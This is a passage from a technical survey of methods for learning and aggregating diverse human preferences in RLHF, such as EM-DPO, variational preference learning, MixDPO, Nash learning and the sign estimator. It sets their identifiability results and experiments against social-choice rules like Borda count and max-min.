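- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
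- The moments of f are finite and do not grow too fast. If mₗ is the average of ‖η‖ˡ, the sum of mₗ^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. This is the Carleman condition, and it ensures that the moments determine f. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it.

The moments of the weight η can be recovered from choices. If the formality scores are t, 0 and −t instead of 1, 0 and −1, the middle response's share for small t is about 1/3 − t²E[η²]/9, which gives the average squared weight, E[η²]. The terms in higher powers of t give higher moments.

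Fox and colleagues need only this kind of local variation for their proof, whereas related proofs needed features with a very wide range. But small differences provide very little information per choice. With t = 0.1, the middle response's share is 32.9% in the evenly split population and 33.3% in the indifferent one, and it takes about 46,000 choices for that gap to equal two standard errors. With t = 1, about 20 choices are enough.

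Real preference data may not meet the conditions. Independence fails if people write their own prompts and people with different tastes ask about different things. The condition on features fails if longer responses always have more bullet points, or if a feature can only be present or absent. The theorem also assumes that the features are known and the reward is linear. Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of reward as an open question.

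The moment condition excludes people who always choose what they prefer, since their weights would be infinite. For everyone else, a large weight may reflect strong feelings or just consistent choices, so an average of the weights gives more influence to consistent people.

### More than one pair per person

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons cannot reveal diverse preferences, however large the dataset, if each person makes only one choice or if nobody records who made each choice. They state their conclusion without these conditions, but the proof depends on them.

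Two choices per person are enough to distinguish the populations in the example. Suppose each person judges two different pairs, and in each pair one response is one unit more formal than the other. In the evenly split population, 39.5% of people choose the more formal response both times, compared with 25% in the indifferent one. More generally, single choices determine the odd moments of f, and joint choices by the same person determine the even ones. Two varied pairs from each person therefore identify the distribution if the other conditions of the theorem hold and a person's errors are independent.

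Learning one person's weights takes much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's choice probabilities determine their weights if the differences between the paired items span the feature space. With 4,096 features, that requires at least 4,096 pairs, and the developer would have to estimate the person's choice probability for each pair. Personalisation therefore depends on using other people's data as well.

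### Mixtures of ranking models

Another line of work seems to contradict the theorem. The Plackett-Luce model extends logistic choice to rankings by assuming that a person uses the logistic formula to pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. A mixture of these models divides the population into k types, each with its own score for every response.

Zhao, Piech and Xia prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) that a mixture of k types over m responses is not identifiable if k is at least (m + 1)/2, even from complete rankings. For example, complete rankings of three responses cannot identify a mixture of two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends this result to partial rankings and choices.

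Both results are right, and they are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Zhao and colleagues keep the same m responses throughout and let each type score them freely, so the data determine only a finite list of probabilities. Fox and colleagues vary the features and require one set of weights to explain a person's choices among all the resulting responses.

In the formality example, the conclusion that people disagree depends on assuming a linear reward. The shares of 44%, 12% and 44% would also arise if everyone gave the middle response a reward 1.33 lower than the other two. A linear reward rules this out, because it never makes the middle response anyone's least favourite. If people do dislike half-formal emails, fitting a linear model will wrongly suggest that the population is divided.

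The negative result also partly concerns exceptional cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that with m ≥ 6 responses, a mixture of up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types is generically identifiable, meaning that identification fails only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. With ten responses, mixtures of up to 24 types are generically identifiable, although some mixtures of six types cannot be identified. One published model of Irish voters had four voting blocs and five candidates, which is outside both guarantees. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

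### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues approximate the distribution by a fixed number K of types and train a separate policy for each. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type, so their method, EM-DPO, uses expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with unobserved groups:

1. Make K copies of the starting language model, one for each type, and set each type's share of the population, sₖ, to 1/K.
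2. For each annotator i, calculate the probability of belonging to type k,

   γᵢₖ = sₖ Πⱼ Pₖ(cᵢⱼ) / Σₗ sₗ Πⱼ Pₗ(cᵢⱼ),

   where Pₖ(cᵢⱼ) is the probability that someone of type k would make annotator i's j-th choice. DPO's formula for the reward gives this probability from the type's policy.
3. Set each sₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over all annotators.
4. Train each policy by DPO, giving annotator i's choices the weight γᵢₖ.
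5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, one of which chooses the more formal response 88% of the time and the other 12%. An annotator who chooses it once belongs to the first type with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.998 if the annotator chooses it three times out of three, and 0.88 if they choose it twice out of three. Each annotator contributes to both policies in proportion to these probabilities, so one uncertain assignment does little harm. For choices among three responses, the method replaces the logistic function with the three-way formula.

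Expectation-maximization can converge to a poor solution from a bad starting point, so Chidambaram and colleagues initialize it with a simple clustering of the annotators. They choose K by checking the policies on extra data from a few people. Memory use grows in proportion to K.

To test the theory about three-way choices, they simulated users who each had one of three personalities. Each user made one choice, among either two or three phrases from a set of 990 about character traits, such as "act wild and crazy". Personalities 1 and 2 had exactly opposite weights and each made up 30% of the population. Personality 3 made up the other 40%. For each personality, the table shows the percentage of test choices that the best-matching policy predicted correctly.

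| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but the policies were still far from those trained with known personalities. Part of the improvement may come simply from having more information, because a choice among three phrases rules out two alternatives instead of one.

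The second experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each simulated user answered 32 questions according to their country's response rates, and the training data paired each answer with a randomly chosen alternative. EM-DPO correctly predicted 71.0% of British choices, compared with 68.1% for ordinary DPO. Its accuracy was also 1.3 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's for Pakistan, but 1.7 points lower for Indonesia and 0.7 points lower for Mexico.

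EM-DPO increased the reward margin for all four countries, and its margins were larger than those of policies trained with known countries. The reward margin is the average difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers. But a policy can have larger margins without predicting more choices correctly, so the accuracy figures are better evidence, and they show little overall gain. The paper also combines the policies into one by minimizing the largest regret of any group. The identification results do not determine whether to combine them this way.

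### Low-rank personal rewards

Types are a coarse approximation, because everyone of the same type has the same reward. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each annotator j a separate reward but limit the ways in which people can differ:

rⱼ(x, y) = θⱼ · ψ(φ(x, y)).

Here ψ compresses the features into k dimensions that all annotators share, and θⱼ contains annotator j's k weights. This is a low-rank model because a table of every annotator's reward for every response has rank at most k.

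With 1,000 annotators and 4,096 features, a separate linear reward for each annotator would require about 4.1 million weights in total. If k = 10 and ψ is linear, the low-rank model requires 40,960 weights for ψ and 10,000 for the annotators, about 80 times fewer in total. Adding a new user requires only ten more weights, because the developer can keep ψ fixed.

Park and colleagues bound how much worse a person's learned policy is than the best policy for that person. Everyone's labels help estimate ψ, but only annotator j's own labels help estimate θⱼ. They prove that, with n labels per person, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than √(k/n), ignoring constants. Halving this limit takes four times as many labels from each person, however many other people take part.

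Their upper bound comes close to this limit but requires people's weights to spread across all k dimensions. The smallest of the k squared singular values of the table of weights must be at least of order N/k, where N is the number of annotators. With 1,000 annotators and ten dimensions, that is on the order of 100. If only ten people care about some dimension, with weights around 1, its squared singular value is about 10. The guarantee therefore does not cover rare tastes, which are among the main reasons to personalise.

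Park and colleagues also analyse a version that needs less computation, with one policy for each cluster of people. With more clusters, each person's policy fits them better but is trained on less data. The part of the bound that depends on the number of labels per person, n, shrinks at about n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), partly because the method must also assign people to clusters.

### Variational preference learning

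Variational preference learning (VPL) has a neural network infer a person's tastes from a few examples. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads several of a person's labelled pairs and returns a Gaussian distribution over a list of numbers z, which represents that person. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximizes

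E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − λ KL(q(z | pairs) ‖ N(0, I)),

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses and q is the encoder's distribution. The second term penalizes the encoder for moving away from a standard Gaussian, so z should contain information about the person only if it improves the predictions. VPL requires a record of which pairs came from the same annotator, but no demographic information. Poddar and colleagues compare its use in a product to a survey of two to eight questions.

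Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, each of whom judged responses by GPT-4's scores for a single quality. With two types of user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, a GPT-2 version of VPL correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The test's design accounts for part of the gap, because they removed the pairs on which all users agreed, and a pooled model can learn little from the rest.

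However, Kim and Kim (2026) later found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often stops using z, a failure known as posterior collapse. With four types of user, the encoder gave everyone the same distribution at every penalty weight they tried, on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. They attribute this to the reward model being able to predict many choices from the text alone, while noisy labels make z hard to learn. Ignoring z then reduces the penalty to zero with little loss of accuracy.

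After the collapse, VPL was no better than a pooled model. On the larger Llama model, VPL predicted 57.1% of choices correctly and the pooled model predicted 57.4%. Collapse was not the only problem, because in one run with two types VPL's accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the pooled model, even though 88% of the numbers in z still varied between users.

Kim and Kim's remedy uses imaginary annotators with opposite preferences, which they create by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a real annotator's pairs. They train the encoder to give the imaginary annotator an average z with the opposite sign and the same variance, so it can no longer produce the same output for everyone. They also use a more flexible distribution for z and let z's influence on the reward vary by user. On the larger model, accuracy rose to 62.2% with four types, but with two types it rose by only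 about one point, to 63.7%.

These experiments show that a few labels can reveal which of two or four known criteria a simulated user follows. Real people's preferences are unlikely to fall into such clear types, and the gain from learning them could be smaller.

### Differences in strength

MixDPO needs neither annotator identities nor repeated choices, because it assumes that people differ only in how strongly they respond to a shared reward. Imai and colleagues write the probability of choosing y₁ as

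P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = E[σ(β(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))],

where the average is over a random sensitivity β. They assume that β has a log-normal or a gamma distribution and estimate its parameters while training the policy by DPO. Both distributions allow only positive values.

This makes MixDPO a mixed logit with one random coefficient. Averaging over β gives a different link function, as it does with annotators of unequal reliability. Keeping β positive avoids the problem of opposite weights cancelling out only by assuming that nobody has opposite weights. If half the population wanted formal responses and half wanted informal ones, MixDPO would learn that formality didn't matter. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

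They compared MixDPO with ordinary DPO on three datasets and two small language models. GPT-4 Turbo judged each policy's responses to 425 prompts against those of the model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from DPO.

| Dataset | Language model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
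|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6* | 62.3* |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6* |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2* |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9* |

The log-normal version never did worse than DPO, although most of its gains were small. The gamma version gained the most on PRISM but lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF, so the results depended heavily on the assumed distribution. All three significant gains were with Pythia. On PRISM, Pythia's average preference margin across demographic groups also rose. Training took 2% longer with the log-normal distribution and about 10% longer with the gamma.

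Imai and colleagues interpret the estimated variance of β as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset. The variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment, which include a wider range of people and values. But β can also vary because some prompts are harder to judge than others, and it would vary even with a single annotator if their attention fluctuated.

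### Distributional preference learning

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for detecting hidden context, also works with anonymous pairs. It predicts a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single reward. In one version the distribution is Gaussian, with mean μ(y) and variance s²(y), and the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is

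Φ((μ(y₁) − μ(y₂)) / √(s²(y₁) + s²(y₂))).

The other version, which is categorical, divides the range of utilities into evenly spaced levels and predicts a probability for each. Both versions learn by maximum likelihood from the same data as an ordinary reward model.

The variance affects how often a response beats different alternatives. Suppose one response has a utility of 0 for everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and −3 to the rest. The first response always beats an alternative that everyone values at −1 and always loses to one that everyone values at 1. The second response beats each of these alternatives half the time. The model can account for this by giving the second response a large variance.

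However, the second response would have the same comparison results if people chose at random whenever they saw it. Random error is one kind of hidden context, so the variance includes it by design. The method also draws the two utilities in a comparison independently, although the same person judges both responses. It therefore cannot represent someone who consistently likes formal responses, or predict what a particular person will choose.

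To summarize the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[s²(y)]),

the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. In 2023 they tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels of HH-RLHF. With Gaussian distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The fall is what one would expect if combining the labels hid which criterion the annotators had used.

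With categorical distributions, r² was 0.63 for the helpfulness labels, 0.53 for the harmlessness labels and 0.41 for the combined labels. Both versions gave the lowest r² for the combined labels, so the method detected the mixture in this test. The sizes of the estimates are much less reliable. For the same helpfulness labels, the Gaussian version attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the categorical version 37%. The categorical value for the harmlessness labels alone is also the same as the Gaussian value for the combined labels, 0.53. A developer who calculated only one r² for a new dataset could not tell from its size whether the annotators had followed different criteria.

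The predicted distributions can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalizes responses with a large variance. On the jailbreak prompts, the Gaussian version preferred the harmful response 20.3% of the time and the categorical version 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same combined labels. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points in both cases. When they scored responses by the mean instead, the Gaussian version preferred the harmful response 30.5% of the time and the categorical version 32.1%, both more often than the ordinary model. The benefit therefore came from using the 1st percentile, which depends even more than the variance on the assumed shape of the distribution.

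## The case for choosing the aggregation rule openly

A developer who knew everyone's preferences exactly would still have to decide what a single policy should do when people disagree. Many researchers approach this through social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. They argue that the developer should state a rule for combining preferences before choosing a loss function, because the rule determines the estimand, and nobody can judge an estimator without knowing its estimand.

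A pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count whether or not anyone intended that, so fitting one means choosing an aggregation rule. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules, and *Differential Voting* (2026) reports experiments in which different losses reproduce different classical voting rules. Preparing the data can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This changes the rule from Borda count to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the policy follows an implicit aggregation rule, "not society's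 preferences".

### Five rules and three winners

Suppose a policy can give one of three responses to a prompt, and the population contains three groups with these utilities:

| Group | Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 30% | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A majority prefers A to B (70% to 30%) and to C (60% to 40%). But A is a poor response for group 2, which would much rather have B, and B is worthless to group 3. Two of the rules below take such losses into account. Max-min picks the response whose worst-off group has the highest utility. Min-max regret measures how much utility each group loses compared with its favourite response, and picks the response for which the largest loss is smallest.

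| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority comparisons won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.25 | A |
| Average utility | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.7 | B |
| Largest regret of any group (lower is better) | 5 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Utility of the worst-off group | 1 | 0 | 2 | C |

The figures for majority comparison and Borda assume that people always choose what they prefer. If each person instead follows a Bradley-Terry model with these utilities, A still beats B, but only by 51.4% to 48.6%, because group 2 almost always chooses B, while the others often choose B despite preferring A. The Borda counts become 0.57 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.32 for C, so B wins. Noise can change the Borda winner, as it did in the student grant example.

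### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | Data that determine the winner | What must be comparable across people |
|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | Anonymous comparisons of every pair | Nothing |
| Borda count | The same, plus a stated distribution of alternatives | Nothing |
| Average utility | Each group's size and reward differences, or a further assumption | Units of utility |
| Min-max regret | Each group's reward differences | Units of utility |
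| Max-min | Each group's rewards, including their absolute level | Units and levels of utility |

We cannot infer the absolute level of anyone's reward from comparisons. If we add 3 to all of group 3's utilities, its members make the same choices, but the max-min winner changes from C to B. The winners under average utility and regret stay the same, because the constant raises every response equally.

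Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They consider rules that score each response using only people's rewards for that response, and require the ranking to be the same for all rewards that fit the data. Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards, plus a constant, meets this requirement. This excludes max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. The proof does not cover min-max regret, because that rule also uses each group's reward for its favourite response. A developer can still use max-min by assuming that everyone values some common option equally, but the assumption then affects who counts as worst off. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) make such an assumption in *The Sign Estimator*, where an "outside option" is worth zero to everyone.

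The winner also depends on the units used for each group's utilities. If we double group 3's utilities, the min-max regret winner changes from B to C. Average utility is less sensitive here, and C overtakes B only if we multiply group 3's utilities by more than six. The Bradley-Terry model puts everyone's utilities in the same units only if everyone's choices are equally noisy.

Average utility is also hard to identify. Anonymous comparisons do not identify it in general, and Aiyer and Shao prove that repeating each comparison a fixed number of times per person does not either. For any such number, they construct two populations that produce the same data but have opposite rankings by average utility. Recording response times may help. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show that these times can make the population's average preference identifiable from anonymous choices. Their drift-diffusion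 model treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of evidence, so people decide faster when they have a strong preference. The result depends on the model being right about what makes people slow, and people also take more time when the responses they compare are longer to read.

### Majority rule and the Borda count

One advantage of majority comparison is that it does not require comparing one person's utility with another's. Each person has one vote on each pair, and the obvious winner is a response that beats every alternative, which voting theorists call the Condorcet winner.

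The objection is that a majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. In the example, groups 1 and 3 lose only 1 unit each if the policy gives B instead of A, while group 2 gains 5. The same minority may also lose on every prompt, since the rule doesn't offset a loss on one prompt with a win on another.

The Borda count's tendency to favour broadly acceptable responses can go too far, ranking a compromise above responses with higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of readers. One group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries have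 the highest Borda count, although under Bradley-Terry choices they win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative.

A Pew survey question about electric cars gave a similar result. Pew asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider one for their next vehicle, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward and was the strong favourite of the Republicans, who made up 45% of the sample. The answer one step above it had the highest Borda count, although it was a compromise that each group ranked only second or third. It is not obvious which answer would be better for a policy that serves everyone.

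### Cycles and Nash learning

Majority comparison does not always produce a winner. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Every response loses to another, although each person's ranking is consistent. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists this as one reason several researchers have proposed alternatives to the Bradley-Terry model.

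Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats the problem as a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt. A policy's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response minus the share who prefer its opponent's. The developer looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average. In the cycle above, this policy gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3. Against an opponent that always gives A, for example, it ties when it gives A, loses 0.3 when it gives B and gains 0.2 when it gives C, so its average payoff is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0. It also breaks even against an opponent that always gives B or one that always gives C.

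Social choice theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. If one response beats all the others, the policy always gives that response, so in the earlier table it would always give A. Nash learning still needs a model of people's preferences, but the model compares two responses and predicts which will win, instead of scoring each response separately. In practice, both players have a KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF.

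The Nash policy mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but disagreement alone does not make it mix them. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, both the Nash policy and RLHF give that response every time when there is no KL penalty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that a tiny change in opinion could reverse the policy completely and that nearly half the population never gets the response it prefers. Its alternative gives each response a probability that reflects the size of the group favouring it. This policy will sometimes give a response that most people like less, and the paper includes a setting for moving gradually from proportional probabilities to the Condorcet winner. Adding a KL penalty to the Nash policy or RLHF also makes the outcome less extreme.

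### How much average utility Nash learning can lose

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning, although it is not designed to maximize average utility, comes as close to the maximum as the data allow in the worst case. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With unlimited data, Nash learning's distortion equals their lower bound for methods that use one comparison per person, D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), where β again measures how consistently people choose. This holds for any reference policy, any limit on KL divergence and any distribution of comparisons that includes every pair. It requires the assumptions behind the lower bound and also that the developer can adjust the policy separately for each prompt.

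For example, Gölz and colleagues suppose a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. Then β is log 99, or about 4.6, and D is 2.34, so a Nash policy achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. For a pooled reward model without a KL limit, they guarantee only 18%, because the bound is D², or about 5.5.

The proof has two steps. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against any permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. The logistic curve is also never far from a straight line over a limited range. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

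σ(β(u − v)) ≤ ½ + β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

After averaging over people and responses, u is the Nash policy's average utility and v is the best policy's. The average win rate on the left is at least one half, so u/4 is at least ℓv, and v/u is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

To see why no method can do better, suppose that 5% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 95% give the special response 0 and every other response about 0.022. With β = 4.6, people's choices split evenly between any two responses, because the minority's strong preference for the special response cancels the majority's weak preference against it. The special response has an average utility of 0.05 and the others 0.021, but the comparisons contain no information about which response is special. If there are many responses, no method can do much better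 than guessing.

In the table of three groups, dividing the utilities by 6 and setting β = 6 gives the same choices as before and a bound of 3.01. The actual ratio is much smaller, at 1.24, because always giving A yields an average utility of 3.4, while always giving B would yield 4.2.

The guarantee holds for the population as a whole, but not necessarily for each group within it. Group 2 gets a utility of 1 from A but would get 6 from B, a ratio well above the bound. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one method can satisfy the bound for many overlapping groups at once. It considers policies that can see a user's custom instructions or stored memory and can therefore respond differently to different people.

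Pooled reward models can do exponentially worse than Nash learning under a KL limit. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response C that the reference policy almost never writes. The fitted rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how each does against C. B may get the higher reward because a tiny minority likes it enough to choose it over C, even if A has a much higher average utility. The KL limit prevents the policy from moving to C, so the policy moves to B. A Nash policy avoids this because its opponent is subject to the same limit, so A and B are mostly compared with each other. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether pooled reward models can fail this badly when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself.

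### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, which requires an assumption about how people differ. They assume that people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that every pattern of deviations is as common as its opposite. Normally distributed weights, a standard choice in economics, have this property.

Under symmetry, a majority prefers one response to another exactly when it has the higher average utility. If two responses have equal averages, anyone who prefers the first has a counterpart who prefers the second equally strongly, so people split evenly. Raising one response's average then makes everyone more likely to choose it. A developer can therefore ignore the size of each majority and look for the reward that puts as many pairs as possible in the order that annotators chose. This is the sign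 estimator. It minimizes

−E[(2Y − 1) · sign(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))],

where Y is 1 if the annotator chose y₁ and 0 otherwise.

The usual Bradley-Terry loss can be biased even when the assumption holds, because it gives less weight to people with strong preferences. When the reward is linear and feature differences are Gaussian, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's reward parameters η. Each person's weight is proportional to the average of p(1 − p) over their choices, which is small for people who are nearly certain. A person's influence levels off as their preferences strengthen, so the paper overstates the effect when it concludes that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. If the feature differences are standard Gaussian, a person whose η has length 1 contributes about 0.21 to the average and one whose η has length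 10 contributes about 0.39, so a tenfold increase in strength less than doubles a person's influence.

The sign of a number does not change smoothly, so gradient-based training cannot use this loss directly. Aouad and colleagues replace it with 2σ(λd) − 1, where d is the difference in reward, and increase λ during training until the curve is close to a step. The rest of the reward-modelling pipeline stays the same.

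For linear rewards, the angle between the estimated and true average weights provably shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). Earlier methods that allowed similarly general differences between people had rates of roughly n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features, which is far too slow with thousands of features. The proof also requires that feature differences take all small values and that enough people have weights near the average. The method recovers only the direction of the weights, so the developer must choose their scale as well as τ.

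Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people based on survey answers from real Americans. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each of them was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted linear utilities to these estimates and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the sign estimator's weights were 41° from the true average, compared with 63° for the standard fit. Its reward disagreed with average utility on about 8% of pairs, compared with about 12% for the standard fit. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five types, even though that method used information about which labels came from the same person.

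These gains did not depend on exact symmetry, since the simulated people did not satisfy it. But one language model produced all the preferences, which may have made the simulated people more alike than the people they were modeled on. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback, though predicting choices accurately does not establish that the reward matches average utility.

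When people's preferences are far from symmetric, the sign estimator follows the majority. In the table it would put A above B, although B has the higher average utility. It also fails on an example that Aouad and colleagues use against the standard method. In that example, 70% of people gain 1 unit from a response and 30% lose a much larger amount. If the loss is 10, the response lowers average utility by 2.3, but 51.2% of choices favour it.

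### When annotators' types are known

Shirali and colleagues also aim for average utility, but use information about annotators instead of assuming symmetry. They start by observing that the ordinary DPO loss replaces the population's average choice probability with the choice probability of a person with average utilities. In the table, the average difference in utility between A and B is −0.8, so such a person would choose A 31% of the time, whereas the population chooses it 51.4% of the time.

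If each annotator labels at least two pairs, a developer can estimate how much people's utility differences vary and correct for this variation. The correction adds ½σ″(m)V to the predicted probability, where m is the average difference, V is its variance across people and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. It is most accurate when people differ only moderately. For A and B, where the true variance is 7.56, the corrected probability is 62%, which overshoots by about half the original error.

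With more information, an exact method exists. Suppose there are k equally common types and someone of each type labels every pair. Multiplying the types' Bradley-Terry probabilities gives odds of exp(kd) for a unanimous vote for y₁ rather than y₂, where d is the average difference in utility. A developer can therefore discard every pair on which the types disagree and fit DPO to the rest, with the reward difference multiplied by k. With unlimited data, this recovers the best policy for average utility.

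The drawback is that it wastes a lot of data. If the three groups in the table were equally large, they would agree about A and B only 7.5% of the time. Ten types who are all undecided would agree 0.2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any loss that recovers the best policy must ignore every pair with disagreement. Their proof assumes that people follow Bradley-Terry models and that the loss depends on the responses only through the two policies' probabilities.

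In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the exact method raised agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies trained directly. However, the experiment drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the method used many more labels per training example than ordinary DPO. The results confirm that the method reduces bias, but they don't show that it would be the best use of a fixed labelling budget.

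A more practical solution is to fit a separate reward model to each type, average the rewards and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every label and still recovers the right policy if the reward models are accurate. The developer must train and store several reward models, and either know the types or infer them from each person's choices, as EM-DPO does.

However, averaging can let a few people with extreme preferences decide the outcome. If group 3 valued C at 30 instead of 3, C would have the highest average utility, even though 90% of people prefer B to C. People who know this have a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues give the example of online raters, who can post extreme scores to move the average towards their own view. They propose a payment system under which people do best by reporting their opinions honestly. This might work for hired annotators but would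 be harder to apply to chatbot users.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) adopts the egalitarian principle that society should maximize the utility of its worst-off members. The method learns a reward model for each group, then trains a policy to maximize the lowest average reward of any group, minus the usual KL penalty. This prevents the policy from sacrificing a minority for larger gains to other groups.

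A policy can also vary its responses, which often helps the worst-off group. Always giving C guarantees each group in the table a utility of at least 2. Giving B one time in seven and C otherwise raises the minimum to 2.57. But the mixed policy's average utility is only 2.9, compared with 4.2 for always giving B, so most people are substantially worse off than they would be with B alone.

Max-min can also let one group that dislikes every response control the policy. Min-max regret avoids this by measuring how far each group falls short of the best it could have had. A group that values every response at nearly zero has little to lose and so has little influence. Chidambaram and colleagues use this rule to combine the separate policies that EM-DPO trains for different groups. Their method trains a single policy by DPO on weighted data, estimates each group's regret, increases the weight of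 groups with high regret, and repeats.

The largest regret of any group fell from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on opinion polls from four countries, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on simulated personalities. Choosing at random among the separate policies did worse than DPO on both, with largest regrets of 3.54 and 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues calculated regret from the rewards implied by their learned policies, so these figures would leave out any loss that those policies failed to represent.

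Estimation errors are particularly serious for both rules because one small group can determine the outcome. If 1,000 people each label one pair, group 3 provides 100 labels, and its standard errors are about 2.4 times those of group 1 when the two groups' choices are equally noisy. Overestimating group 3's utility for B by 1 unit changes the average by only 0.1, but changes the group's estimated regret by a full unit. With many small groups, the one that appears worst off may appear so by chance. Collecting more labels from small groups helps, and the developer can still weight groups by population when calculating averages.

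The results also depend on how the developer defines the groups. If groups 2 and 3 were merged, their average utilities would be 1 for A, 4.5 for B and 2.25 for C. Max-min would then select B instead of C, even though nobody's preferences had changed and the former group 3 gets nothing from B. Average utility avoids this problem because it is the same however the developer divides people up.

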